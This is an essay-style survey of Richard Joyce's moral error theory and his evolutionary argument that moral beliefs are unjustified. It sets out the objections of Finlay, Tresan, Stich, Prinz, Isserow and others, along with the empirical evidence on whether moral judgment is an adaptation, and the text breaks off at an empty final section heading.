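# Richard Joyce's The Evolution of Morality and the evolutionary case for moral error theory

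## Joyce's two books and his argument that moral claims are untrue

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, argues that the human habit of judging acts right or wrong is probably a biological adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped our ancestors reproduce. He also argues that this origin leaves our moral beliefs without justification. His earlier book, *The Myth of Morality* (2001), used a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion. It held that all or nearly all moral claims are untrue, because people who make them presuppose reasons for action that nobody has. This view is called moral error theory. Joyce added that people who accept it might keep moral talk as a useful fiction, and he restated both ideas in *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024).

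Readers of these books often confuse three conclusions: that moral beliefs are false, that they are unjustified, and that moral realism is mistaken. A belief can be unjustified and still true, as when a gambler is certain for no good reason that a horse will win, and it does. So the main conclusion of the 2006 book, justification skepticism, leaves open whether some moral beliefs are true. Lillehammer's *Debunking morality* (2003) had already distinguished several ways in which discoveries about morality might undermine moral judgments. One is the discovery that the judgments rest on ignorance or false belief, from which it follows that they are unjustified.

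Moral realists hold that there are moral facts and that these do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Moral anti-realism* (2007) lists three ways to reject realism: error theory, noncognitivism and non-objectivism. Noncognitivists hold that people typically use moral sentences to express approval or issue disguised commands, not to assert anything. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that our own attitudes or practices make them what they are. Unlike error theorists, neither group has to think that ordinary people are mistaken when they call cruelty wrong.

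The name "error theory" comes from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who opened his *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by declaring that there are no objective values. Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, combined this idea with evolutionary theory. Ruse recalled in *The New Atlantis* that he had at first believed statements of fact and statements of value were completely separate, and that Mackie's review of his 1979 book on sociobiology led him to think differently. He announced his new position in "Evolutionary Ethics," a 1986 article in the journal *Zygon*. Ruse holds that morality is an illusion that natural selection gave us because it makes us cooperate.

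In his 2000 paper "Darwinian Ethics and Error", Joyce defended Ruse and argued that evolution does not vindicate morality. Some philosophers had inferred that if natural selection gave us the tendency to think of some acts as required, then moral concepts are sound. Joyce replied that if thinking of an act as required helped our ancestors, that explains why people think it but does not make the act required. He thought error theory was the more plausible conclusion.

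### Practical clout

Joyce defines a moral judgment as an assertion that some act is required, forbidden, deserved and so on, which also expresses the speaker's commitment to a standard. Such assertions are peculiar because people maintain them whatever the person judged wants. Joyce illustrates this with two cases. Someone who tells a traveller that she ought to catch the 2.30 train will drop the advice on learning that she doesn't want to go where the train goes. But people who condemn a villain for what he did don't take the condemnation back on learning that he wanted to do exactly that and regrets nothing.

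Moral demands are inescapable, meaning that they apply to a person whatever he wants. So are many other demands, such as the rules of etiquette, which apply even to people who despise etiquette. Joyce's own example is gladiatorial combat, whose rules applied to a man in the arena whether or not he cared about them. If his life depended on breaking those rules, he might have had no reason at all to obey them. Joyce thinks we see murder differently, because we assume that the murderer had a real reason not to kill, regardless of his desires. Joyce calls this further element authority, and he calls inescapability and authority together practical clout. A reason that a person has whatever his desires or interests is a categorical reason.

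### The argument of 2001

Joyce starts from two discarded concepts. When Europeans first met the peoples of the South Pacific, they heard them call certain things *tapu*, which involved a pollution that objects could carry, that spread by contact and that ritual washing could remove. European chemists of the time believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly stored in anything that burns and released in the flame. People agreed well enough on how to apply these words, but a chemist who pointed at a fire and said that phlogiston was escaping was still wrong, because phlogiston does not exist.

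But people can be wrong about something without its being unreal. They once thought that water was an element, and when they discovered that it is a compound, no one concluded that there is no water. Joyce separates the two kinds of case with a translation test. He states it for phlogiston, but it is easier to see with witches. If a foreign community had a word for certain women whom they feared and avoided, but firmly denied that these women had any supernatural powers, we would not translate the word as "witch". So supernatural power is a *non-negotiable* part of our concept of a witch, and since no woman has it, there are no witches.

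An error theorist therefore has to identify a non-negotiable commitment (the conceptual step) and then show that nothing in the world meets it (the substantive step). Joyce's argument about morality runs roughly as follows.

1. If a person morally ought to do something, then he ought to do it whether or not he cares to, and whether or not it serves his desires or interests.
2. If a person morally ought to do something, then he has a reason to do it.
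3. So if a person morally ought to do something, he has a reason to do it whatever his desires and interests.
4. There are no such reasons, because all reasons depend on the agent's desires and interests.
5. So nobody ever has a moral obligation.

*On the Validity of A Simple Argument for Moral Error Theory* argues that Joyce's argument, as he presents it, is invalid because line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2. Even if a person's obligation would survive a change in his desires, and he now has a reason to act, that reason might not survive the change. The inference works if line 2 is read as a truth about the concept of obligation, which holds however his desires might change. Joyce does think of it that way, so I would not put much weight on the gap. The argument is more vulnerable in its conceptual claim (lines 1 and 2) and its substantive claim (line 4).

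Evolution does not appear in any of the argument's five lines. The 2001 book has a chapter on it, but someone who thought moral judgment was a recent cultural invention could still accept the whole argument.

Joyce says "untrue" where others say "false" because some philosophers hold that a sentence whose subject does not exist, such as "The present king of France is wise", is neither true nor false. He applies the term only to sentences that ascribe a moral property to something and to sentences that imply them. "Theft is not wrong" may well be true, because it only denies that theft has a moral property.

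### Do moral claims presuppose clout?

Stephen Finlay, who describes himself as a former error theorist, attacks the conceptual claim. In *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008), he accepts line 4, agreeing that no value has authority over people regardless of their desires, but argues that moral claims do not require such authority. On his account, to call an act wrong is to say that it frustrates some end or violates some standard. Speakers leave the end unstated because they assume that everyone shares it, just as a rugby captain in a mid-game huddle does not begin each instruction with "if you want us to score".

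Joyce's best evidence is the way we judge villains. We condemn the Nazis or Charles Manson without asking what they valued, and Joyce takes this to show that the judgment is not relative. Finlay answers that it shows only that the judgment is not relative to Manson's ends, and that it may still be relative to the ends of the people judging him. Similarly, people can agree that an apple is bad without thinking that its badness has any authority for the apple.

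Joyce also appeals to blame. He thinks that to blame someone is to hold that they failed to respond to reasons that had authority for them. But we do not blame people for ignoring good prudential reasons, so ignoring a reason cannot be enough to warrant blame. Finlay suggests that blame is a response to character, and in particular to a person's indifference to things that matter to us.

Disputes between people with different fundamental moral standards are harder for Finlay to explain, since on his account the two sides seem to be talking past each other. He says that such disputes are rarer than philosophers suppose. Opponents of abortion, for example, try to show that a fetus is an innocent person, which assumes that the other side also objects to killing innocent persons. When fundamental standards do differ, speaking as if the other person shared one's standard is a way of demanding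 that they adopt it, and the force of that demand comes from rhetoric rather than from the meaning of the moral word.

Finlay's second objection grants that everyone assumes morality has absolute authority. For most of history people took motion to be absolute, yet a sailor who saw one ship at anchor and another adrift spoke the truth if he said that only the second had moved. Finlay proposes that the truth of such a claim depends on the condition under which people apply the concept. Whatever their theory of motion, people say a thing has moved when they suppose it has changed position relative to something. Similarly, they call an act wrong when they suppose it frustrates certain ends. The concept of a witch is different, because people called a woman a witch only when they supposed she had supernatural powers.

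Joyce replied in the same journal, and Finlay's *Errors upon Errors* (2010) quotes the reply at length in answering it. Joyce complains, among other things, that Finlay attacked the wrong thing. He says the error theory depends on "non-institutional categorical imperatives", demands that bind people whatever they want and that do not come from any code of rules. He says the relativity of moral claims was a side issue, which he had raised only to block one defence of such demands. I think Finlay has the better argument here. A demand that is relative neither to anyone's desires nor to any institution is an unrelativised "ought". If moral claims are relative to ends in the way Finlay describes, they are not demands of that sort, and the conceptual claim fails.

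Joyce's other main complaint is stronger. He objects that a judge at Nuremberg who prefaced his condemnation with "According to our standards" would say too little and would shift attention from what the Nazis did to how we happen to feel about it. Finlay agrees that this judge would say too little, but denies that his theory attributes those words to the judge. If the unstated end is general human wellbeing, the judge is talking about wellbeing, not about us. He can even truthfully add that the acts were wrong regardless of anyone's moral standards, since they damaged human wellbeing whatever anyone thought of it. Finlay concedes that some speakers do sometimes want their words to have more force than anything in the world gives them. One would expect to find such speakers at Nuremberg, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary cases.

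Finlay's judge still cannot truthfully tell the defendants that they had a reason to stop if nothing they cared about gave them one. In 2006 Joyce observed that we are uncomfortable calling a murder wrong and then adding that the murderer had no reason to refrain. This is a fair observation about how people talk. But Finlay points out that we dislike the second remark even on its own, and that Joyce's own theory of reasons commits him to it about some murderers. The discomfort may come from our views about reasons rather than from the meaning of "wrong".

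By 2006 Joyce had become less confident about what is built into moral concepts, and he put more weight on what moral talk is for. He thinks moral talk could not keep playing its part in our lives if people dropped the assumption of clout, while Finlay thinks it could. The translation test will not settle this disagreement, since Joyce grants that it is not a widely usable decision procedure. I think the conceptual claim plausibly holds for much moral talk but has not been shown to hold for all of it, and an error theory needs it to hold for all or nearly all. Mackie himself may not have claimed so much. In *Not Just Errors*, Moberger (2017) reads him as holding that only some moral judgments carry the commitment to objective values.

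Jon Tresan (2010), in *Question authority*, argues against Joyce's 2006 book that moral realists can accept most of its account of moral attitudes and practices. Besides the conclusion that moral obligations are myths, they have to reject only one of Joyce's claims, and Tresan argues that it should be rejected anyway. He defends "moral naturalism without clout", the position named in his subtitle. Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are the kind of facts the sciences study, and such facts look much easier to find if they need not give every person a reason to comply. If Tresan is right, some moral claims could be true even if Joyce is correct about how moral judgment evolved.

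### Do any reasons bind everyone?

Most opponents of error theory leave the conceptual claim alone and attack line 4. Joyce has called this their only hope.

Joyce's case for line 4 begins with a claim he shares with Bernard Williams, that a person's reasons must be able to motivate that person. He then adopts a formula from Michael Smith: a person has a reason to do something if an improved version of himself, better informed and reasoning well, would want his actual self to do it. Smith hoped that everyone's improved selves would want the same things, which would give us reasons that bind everyone. Joyce sees no grounds for expecting this, because the improved self starts from the actual person's desires. A villain whose information and logic were corrected might still want to do villainous things.

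Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) contains the standard reply. We often want to do something because we see a reason to do it. A woman sees that a stranger is in pain, takes this as a reason to help, and so comes to want to help. Her desire helps explain what she does, but it is not the source of the reason. So even if reasons must be able to move us, it does not follow that they depend on desires we already have.

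Joyce also distinguishes what a person has reason to do from what it is rational for him to do, given what he believes. A man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason not to drink it, though he is not irrational if he does. Joyce's opponents can apply the same distinction to Williams's example of a husband who treats his wife badly and sees no reason to stop. Perhaps the husband has a reason to stop but fails to see it, which would make him cruel but not irrational.

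Joyce can still ask what makes it true that the husband has this reason. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard look for the answer in what it is to be a rational agent, and others take facts about reasons to be basic. Both answers are controversial, and Joyce puts the burden of proof on the people who give them, which seems reasonable to me. But if they don't meet it, that shows only that nobody has yet established that there are categorical reasons, which is not enough to establish line 4, the claim that there are none.

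Terence Cuneo worries that line 4 proves too much. If no reasons hold regardless of our desires, then presumably evidence does not give us such reasons to believe things either, and nobody has any reason to believe the error theory. Cosker-Rowland sets out this objection in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*. Jonas Olson replies that reasons for belief are not like moral reasons, while Bart Streumer accepts that they are alike and rejects both. An error theorist can also reply that his arguments are meant to show that the theory is true, which it could be even if nobody had a reason to believe it. Joyce has fewer replies available than most error theorists. His 2006 argument needs a standard of justification that moral beliefs fail and other beliefs meet, so Olson's reply would suit him better than Streumer's.

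### The case in 2024

In the 2024 book Joyce no longer relies only on the argument from categorical reasons. Moberger and Olson (2025), in *How to Argue for the Error Theory*, report that he now offers several different kinds of argument, and that he criticises both Mackie and his younger self for relying too heavily on one or two master arguments. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, identifies three arguments in the book: that moral facts have no place in a naturalistic world, that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs, and that moral facts would require a moral responsibility that does not exist.

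Joyce's overall case for error theory works by elimination. According to the chapter outline in Morris's (2025) review *Morality*, Joyce argues in turn against noncognitivism, non-naturalist realism, non-objectivism, naturalism, and accounts of morality that do without responsibility, which leaves error theory. His case therefore depends less on any one claim about reasons, but the conclusion does not follow if he fails to rule out even one rival.

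Sinclair (2025), in *Richard Joyce's Argument by Elimination for Moral Error Theory*, tries to defend one rival to error theory. Joyce argues that ordinary moral talk is committed to robust moral facts because ordinary speakers treat belief as a condition of sincerity, so that a person who calls stealing wrong without believing it is insincere. Sinclair rejects this argument, and a distinction between minimal and robust belief from his earlier paper *The moral belief problem* shows where it is vulnerable. In the minimal sense, a belief is any state of mind that people express when they sincerely use a sentence with the grammar of an assertion, and a noncognitivist can accept that moral speakers have beliefs of this kind. Joyce needs ordinary speakers to mean something more robust by belief, and I doubt that their views about sincerity are precise enough to show that they do.

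Jaquet objects that Joyce's argument against naturalism presupposes a world containing only physical facts, and he sees several reasons to reject that restriction. Moberger and Olson, who are more sympathetic to error theory, think the argument resembles Mackie's more closely than Joyce acknowledges, and they find his case against non-naturalism less persuasive than Mackie's. Morris notes that the arguments against naturalism go back to the 2001 book. If they still depend on claims about authority, the dispute with Finlay and Tresan applies to the new book as much as to the old one. Joyce answered all four sets of comments from the symposium in *Replies to Critics* (2025), published in the same issue.

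Morris remarks that the 2024 book basically leaves out the debunking argument of 2006. Joyce has therefore argued at length for error theory twice without relying on the claim that moral judgment is an adaptation. Only the 2006 argument, which is about justification, depends on where moral judgment came from.

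## The evidence that moral judgment is an adaptation

When Joyce calls morality innate, he means that it is a biological adaptation, not that it appears whatever a child's upbringing. He thinks natural selection produced the tendency to make moral judgments at all, while culture largely determines which acts people judge right or wrong. He begins with the easier problem of how selection could favour helping others to one's own disadvantage.

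### How helping evolves

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if helpers have fewer offspring as a result, because relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that this can happen if rB > C, where B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, C is the number the helper loses and r measures how closely the two are related. Suppose helping gives the recipient three extra offspring and leaves the helper with one fewer. Selection then favours helping a full sibling, for whom r is 0.5 and rB is 1.5, but not a first cousin, for whom r is 0.125 and rB is only 0.375.

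If the benefit were 1.5 instead of 3, the rule would not favour helping even a sibling. Levy and Levy (2020) point out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* that the rule sometimes predicts conflict between parents and their offspring. So kinship alone cannot explain why people believe they should put family first.

Unrelated animals can still gain by trading help. Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, and each time either can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. A "tit-for-tat" player helps at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever its partner did last time. Two such players each gain 2 per meeting. A defector, which never helps, gains 3 from its first meeting with a tit-for-tat player and nothing after that. If w is the chance that another meeting follows, the pair can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings, so cooperation brings each of them 2/(1 − w), which exceeds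 the defector's 3 when w is greater than one third. In general, w has to exceed C/B, where C is what the helper gives up and B is what its partner gains.

This condition specifies when a population of reciprocators can resist defectors, but it does not explain how reciprocity started. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 at each first meeting and gets nothing back. It is also uncertain whether our ancestors met the same partners often enough. Pölzler (2017) notes in *Are moral judgements adaptations* that they may already have been living in larger and looser societies than the models assume by the time moral judgment appeared.

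Helping can also benefit the helper through reputation, when third parties who have heard of someone's generosity choose that person as a partner or mate. Groups with many helpers may also outcompete groups with few. Joyce thinks such group selection, probably acting more on cultures than on genes, may have been a major factor in the evolution of morality, but his "hunch" is that reciprocity came first.

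None of these models includes moral judgment. A worker honeybee dies when she stings a mammal to defend the hive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains her sacrifice by kin selection without supposing that she thinks she ought to make it. Levy and Levy argue more generally that models of this kind explain behaviour, not beliefs or concepts. Joyce also distinguishes helping from moral judgment, so he must also explain why creatures already somewhat inclined to help would have done better by thinking of helping as required.

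### What conscience adds

Joyce argues that moral judgment helps people cooperate by countering weakness of will. The rewards of cooperation usually come late, while the rewards of cheating are immediate. A hunter who has agreed to share his meat may know that keeping his partner's trust is worth more to him than one large meal, but he is hungry now, and he may be too tired or distracted to think carefully about next month. If he sees sharing only as something that serves his interests, he can reconsider whenever he is tempted, whereas the thought that he *must* share ends his deliberation. Joyce hypothesizes that natural selection produced conscience as "a special motivational mechanism" for cooperation, because people who had it cooperated more reliably than people who relied on desire and calculation.

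Selection might have given us a stronger desire to cooperate instead of a capacity for moral judgment, much as it gave parents a strong desire to protect their children. Joyce replies that human cooperation is too complex for that. The behavior it involves varies with the group and the available resources, so a tendency to moralize whatever rules local cooperation requires would work better than a fixed desire for one kind of act.

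Conscience also affects how other people behave. Someone known to regard promises as binding is a safer partner than someone who reconsiders them when their interests change, and people are less likely to cheat a person known to think cheats deserve punishment. Joyce therefore treats moral judgment as a commitment to others as well as to oneself.

Joyce uses *projection* to explain psychologically why moral demands seem to come from outside us and to have practical clout. On his account, emotions such as anger and disgust largely cause our moral judgments, but we experience the wrongness as a feature of the act and our emotion as a response to it. We could more easily set a moral demand aside if we thought of it as our own feeling.

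Joyce's experimental evidence includes a 2005 study by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, who hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word ("often" or "take"). The participants judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained their word. Some even found fault with a student representative who had merely picked discussion topics that would interest people. But Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies that induced disgust and found only a small average effect, which vanished when they corrected for publication bias. Such experiments could also show at most that emotion influences moral judgment, which would be true even if people had learned to moralize from their parents.

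Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, raises a different difficulty. Joshua Greene's brain-imaging work suggests that people reach some moral judgments, especially about impersonal harms, by reasoning that involves little emotion. If so, the projection of emotion can't explain why those judgments seem objective, and it is unclear where they get their clout.

In 1988 the economist Robert Frank offered an account of commitment that does not rely on moral judgment. He argued that emotions such as guilt evolved to stop us grabbing short-term rewards. Because these emotions come with blushing and other signs that are hard to fake, they also show others whom they can trust. Joyce sees his theory as a supplement to Frank's. Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, thinks the two compete, since selection is unlikely to produce a new mechanism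 when it can adapt emotions that already serve the same purpose. Joyce needs to show only that moral judgment helped enough to be worth having, not that it was the best possible device. But if emotions had already made people reliable, the extra benefit may have been small.

Levy and Levy object that cooperation is not the only area in which temptation threatens long-term interests. People also had to store food and build shelters before bad weather came. By Joyce's reasoning, selection should have produced similar safeguards there, such as the belief that approaching winter is a reason to gather food. If such an origin undermined moral beliefs, it would also threaten prudential beliefs, and perhaps beliefs about what the evidence supports, on which Joyce's own theory depends. The social half of his account offers a partial answer, because preparing for winter doesn't require convincing others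 that one is trustworthy, but this doesn't answer the objection to the half about weakness of will.

### Chimpanzees, language and guilt

The primatologist Frans de Waal holds that other animals follow rules that they enforce on one another. In *Natural normativity* (2014), he defines normativity as adherence to an ideal or standard and finds ample evidence of it in how animals treat their social relationships. Capuchin monkeys, for example, protest when a companion gets a better reward for a similar task.

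Joyce grants chimpanzees desires, aversions and inhibitions. A chimpanzee can want a rival punished and can hold back for fear of punishment, but Joyce denies that it can think the rival has transgressed or deserves punishment. He thinks that having such concepts requires understanding that certain words convey approval or disapproval within a community of speakers, and therefore requires language. Much of this dispute depends on how morality is defined. If adherence to a standard is enough, de Waal's animals have the beginnings of morality, but the observations he relies on don't show that they have thoughts about what anyone deserves.

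Joyce combines this claim with Robin Dunbar's theory of the origin of language. Monkeys and apes maintain their alliances by grooming, which takes up more of the day as a group grows. Dunbar proposed that talk replaced grooming in larger human groups. Through gossip, people could also learn about behaviour they had not seen, which made reputation, and with it indirect reciprocity, far more important. Joyce also thinks language made some emotions possible, including guilt, which he puts at the centre of conscience. Unlike fear, guilt involves the judgment that one has done wrong and might make amends.

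Isserow sees a tension in Joyce's account, since using language is already a form of cooperation in which people share information. If moral judgment requires language, our ancestors must have been cooperating extensively before they made moral judgments, so they had less need of a new motive to cooperate. Joyce could reply, Isserow suggests, that simple cooperation made language possible and that moral judgment then supported more demanding kinds of cooperation. He would have to say what those kinds were and why they needed moral judgment.

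Stich has a simpler objection to the role of guilt. People feel guilty after they have done something wrong, so it is unclear how guilt could keep them from doing it. They may foresee the guilt and want to avoid it, but Stich says he doesn't return a lost wallet to spare himself a bad feeling, and most of his students said much the same about their own decisions. Even if people do foresee guilt, they are moved by a belief about the emotion rather than by the emotion itself. This objection weakens Joyce's claim that guilt is central, but not his main hypothesis, because the thought that one must return the wallet comes before the decision.

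### Do all societies moralize?

Joyce argues that the tendency to make moral judgments exists in every known society. He cites the moral precepts in the Egyptian Book of the Dead and the Mesopotamian epic of Gilgamesh.

Prinz (2008), in *Acquired moral truths*, objects that moral codes vary enormously. Some societies have practised headhunting, cannibalism or slavery, and some are nearly egalitarian while others have rigid classes. In his reply of the same year, Joyce points out that he never claimed all societies share the same moral rules. If headhunters have strict views about whose head one may take, they are making moral judgments, so Prinz's examples help to show that the tendency to make such judgments is universal.

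Stich's version of the objection is harder to answer. Joyce's definition of moral judgment is demanding. He thinks, for example, that a linguistic convention ties such judgments to the speaker's own standards. His evidence is that it sounds odd to say that the Elgin Marbles morally ought to go back to Greece but that one subscribes to no moral standard that commends returning them. We know almost nothing about whether such a remark would have sounded odd in ancient Mesopotamia. Stich suspects that moral judgments this elaborate are a fairly recent habit of Western and Western-influenced cultures. Fraser's *The nature of moral judgements and the extent of the moral domain* defends Joyce by challenging the empirical evidence behind this suspicion.

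Joyce could also relax the definition of moral judgment. If it includes any approval or disapproval of conduct, then moral judgment is probably universal, as Pölzler observes. But people can approve and disapprove without supposing that anyone has a categorical reason to comply, so loosening the definition makes the universality of moral judgment weaker evidence about clout.

Even if moral judgment were universal, that would not establish that it is an adaptation. Pölzler gives the example of navels, which everyone has because everyone had an umbilical cord. Nearly everyone wears clothes, and we explain that by intelligence and weather. A trait can also be an adaptation without being universal. Calluses are an adaptation, but they appear only on skin that undergoes enough friction.

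Stich's last question is why reciprocity should have a special place in the story when norms about food, sex, the dead and deference to superiors are just as widespread. He and Chandra Sripada propose that people have a psychological system for acquiring whatever norms their neighbours enforce, which also makes them want to comply and to punish violators. Joyce acknowledges such norms, and includes bodily conduct and social rank in his own list of widespread moral topics. His hypothesis can allow that a capacity which evolved for cooperation later spread to other matters, but then the content of existing moral codes gives little support to the claim that cooperation came first.

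### What children distinguish

Joyce finds developmental evidence in the moral/conventional task, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues devised. An experimenter describes a transgression to a child, such as hitting another child or breaking a school dress rule. The experimenter then asks how serious it is, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong elsewhere. Turiel's group found that American children of about three already treat the two kinds of transgression differently. They think that hitting is wrong even if the teacher permits it, but that the dress rule depends on the teacher or the school.

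Joyce takes this as strong evidence of innateness. Punishment can teach a child which acts get her into trouble, but he doubts that general learning could give her the idea that some acts are wrong whatever anyone says. Levy and Levy cite a 1990 review by Howard Gabennesch, who found that the distinction appeared only in the late teens in some studies and described cues from which children could learn it. Pölzler notes that something can develop without teaching and still not be an adaptation. Noam Chomsky, for example, held that language is innate but probably a by-product of large and complex brains.

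Cultures also draw the distinction in different places. Richard Shweder reported in the 1980s that Indians moralized matters of food, clothing and sex that Americans regarded as conventional. In 1993 Haidt and colleagues asked people about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Brazilians tended to call this immoral, while Americans were more likely to find it merely repellent. Answers also varied with social class. Joyce's argument requires only that all cultures draw the distinction, not that they draw it in the same place.

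Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested the distinction between moral and conventional rules using serious harms instead of the schoolyard incidents of earlier studies. One case was a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more people thought the whipping acceptable if it happened 300 years ago, when it was common practice, than if it happened recently. Judgments about the abuse of prisoners and other grave harms also depended on whether an authority had approved the act. Turiel's theory predicts that neither the date nor an authority's permission should matter. Defenders of Turiel can reply that some respondents may have thought whipping was once the only way to keep order at sea, and so were responding to different circumstances rather than deferring to authority.

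In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler and colleagues (2015) examined a similar question in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. They found substantial evidence that adults condemn a harmful act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities accept it. A person can consider a distant wrong less bad and still consider it wrong, so this result does not show that these societies lack moral judgments in Joyce's sense. But it is evidence against the pattern that Turiel found being a human universal.

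Surveys of adults address a related claim, that ordinary people take morality to be objective by default. In *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), Goodwin and Darley told participants that someone disagreed with them and asked whether one of the two must be mistaken. Participants treated ethical statements as more objective than statements about convention or taste, but they treated statements about abortion as much less objective than statements about robbery. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian and colleagues varied who was disagreeing. Participants were most inclined to say that one side must be wrong when both sides came from the participants' own culture, less inclined when one belonged to a remote tribe, and least inclined when one was an extraterrestrial.

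Both studies offered people few ways to describe their view. Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, explained a wider range of positions and let people choose among them. Most answers were anti-realist, though people gave different kinds of answers on different issues. None of these surveys measures clout directly, since someone might think that a rule holds only within her culture but still binds every member, whatever that member wants. But projection is supposed to make nearly everyone see morality as part of the world, and the surveys suggest that people often don't.

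### Learning, by-products and an unknown past

Prinz thinks that morality is learned. On his view, we inherit emotions that are not specifically moral, and adults train children to direct them at particular acts. Our evolved dispositions are too vague to guide conduct alone, so cultures supply the rules. But Prinz also says that people in some small societies behave well out of natural kindness, without moral rules. According to Rosas (2012), Joyce pointed out in his reply that this contradicts Prinz's claim that all societies need rules. Rosas suggests that Prinz could avoid the contradiction by denying that small societies do without rules. Prinz could then still hold that morality is learned, but he would lose his example of people who live without morality.

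The biologist Francisco Ayala offers another alternative, that moral judgment is a by-product of general intelligence, and in particular of our ability to foresee consequences, compare outcomes and choose between actions. He thinks natural selection favoured these abilities for other purposes, such as making tools. Isserow doubts that these abilities are enough, since moral competence also seems to need empathy and other emotions that we share with apes. The by-product hypothesis is still hard to rule out, because one would have to show that intelligence and emotion could not have produced moral judgment without further selection.

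Levy and Levy look for signs that the brain is specialized for moral judgment. In one of the studies they cite, Parkinson and colleagues (2011) scanned people who were reading about harmful, dishonest or disgusting acts, and found no area that was active in all judgments of moral wrongness and only in those. This is weak evidence against Joyce, who does not expect morality to occupy a single region. As Levy and Levy acknowledge, selection may have put existing mechanisms to a new use.

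Joyce has never presented the hypothesis as established. The abstract of his *Précis of The Evolution of Morality* (2008) describes the book as advocating it "provisionally". Pölzler reports that by 2013 Joyce had accepted that neither universality nor early development gives it strong support without further argument. By then he also thought there might be no single correct definition of moral judgment, so moral judgment could be an adaptation on one acceptable definition but not on another. The hypothesis remains a plausible account of how moral judgment *could* have evolved, but none of the evidence clearly favours it over the view that people learn to moralize by using emotions and intelligence that evolved for other reasons.

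Isserow argues that uncertainty about how moral judgment evolved threatens moral knowledge. She accepts for the sake of argument that some evolutionary histories, such as the one Joyce proposes, would deprive us of moral knowledge, and that others, such as the one Ayala proposes, would not. Since we can't tell which kind we had, she concludes that we should suspend judgment about whether our moral faculties are reliable.

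Isserow compares our position to that of Leia, who takes part in an experiment that gives some people a placebo and others a drug that causes beliefs about colours unrelated to the colours in front of them. Leia doesn't know which pill she took or how many people got the drug. She looks at a square and believes it is yellow. Isserow says that even if Leia took the placebo, she does not know that the square is yellow, because she has no idea whether to trust her eyes. If this is right, a sceptic about morality needs Joyce's hypothesis only to be a live possibility that we cannot exclude. Isserow admits that the case for suspending judgment is not conclusive and may not apply to everyone. For example, people with good reason to believe that God supervised human evolution would not be in Leia's position.

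## From the origin of moral beliefs to their lack of justification

If Joyce's hypothesis is right, people make moral judgments because doing so made their ancestors better cooperators. In *The Evolution of Morality*, he argues that anyone who learns this should stop trusting their moral beliefs.

1. Natural selection gave humans the capacity for moral judgment because it helped their ancestors cooperate.
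2. This explanation nowhere states or presupposes that any moral judgment is true.
3. Moral naturalism does not bring their truth back in, because nothing that the explanation mentions could be a moral fact.
4. So moral beliefs come from a process that is independent of their truth.
5. So they are unjustified, unless we find new grounds for them.

Joyce supports the final inference with a thought experiment. In it, you have believed for years that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes exactly this belief. Another pill makes people believe that he won. After your discovery, you no longer have any reason to prefer your belief to its opposite, and Joyce says that it belongs on "the dubious list", although the discovery does not show that it is false. You could get it off the list by reading some history.

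An evolutionary origin is not enough to make a belief unjustified. Our capacity for arithmetic presumably evolved too, and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that 1 + 1 = 2. Singer (2006), in his review *The Evolution of Morality*, uses an example about leopards to explain Joyce's contrast between arithmetical and moral beliefs. If three leopards go into a thicket and two come out, someone who concludes that the thicket is safe will probably leave fewer descendants than someone who subtracts correctly, so we cannot explain why arithmetic was useful without assuming that the sums were right. But a hunter who thinks he must share his meat will share it and keep his partner's trust whether or not he has any such duty.

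Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, disputes Joyce's contrast between moral and mathematical beliefs. He argues that if arguments of this kind undermine moral beliefs, they undermine mathematical beliefs too, and that people miss this partly because they confuse arithmetic with logic. Logic can express the leopard problem without mentioning numbers: a leopard went in, then another, then yet another; one came out, then another, and no others did; so some leopard is still inside. Being right about that would keep people alive even if numbers did not exist. Joyce may therefore need to contrast moral beliefs with something else, such as beliefs about boulders, since an explanation of why it helps to notice boulders has to mention boulders.

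The conclusion of the 2006 argument is justification skepticism rather than error theory. On this view, torture may be wrong, but we have no grounds for believing that it is or that it isn't.

### The version of 2001

*The Myth of Morality* also contains an evolutionary argument, but for the stronger conclusion that moral judgments are probably false. Joyce gives the example of John, who is neurotically paranoid about Sally. John would judge that Sally was out to get him whatever she did, so his judgments give us no reason to think that she is. Joyce thinks moral judgments likewise give us no reason to think they are true, since making them would have helped our ancestors even if they were not true.

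Berker's lecture handout *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) lays out the remaining step. John's paranoia does not make it unlikely that Sally is plotting, because paranoid people sometimes have enemies. To conclude that he is probably wrong, we need an independent reason to think that Sally is harmless. Similarly, Joyce needs an independent reason to think that moral demands are unlikely to exist. He gives a version of an argument from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral opinions. Berker objects that if Harman's argument can show that moral demands are unlikely, it can establish the whole conclusion without appealing to evolution.

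Evolution might still help Harman by explaining moral opinion without moral facts, but upbringing and ordinary emotion could explain it without them just as well. Sinclair similarly argues in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* (2018) that Joyce's 2006 argument could start from a sociological explanation of moral judgment instead of a biological one. This partly helps Joyce, because the evidence that moral judgment is an adaptation is inconclusive and his scepticism could survive without it.

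### From the capacity to particular beliefs

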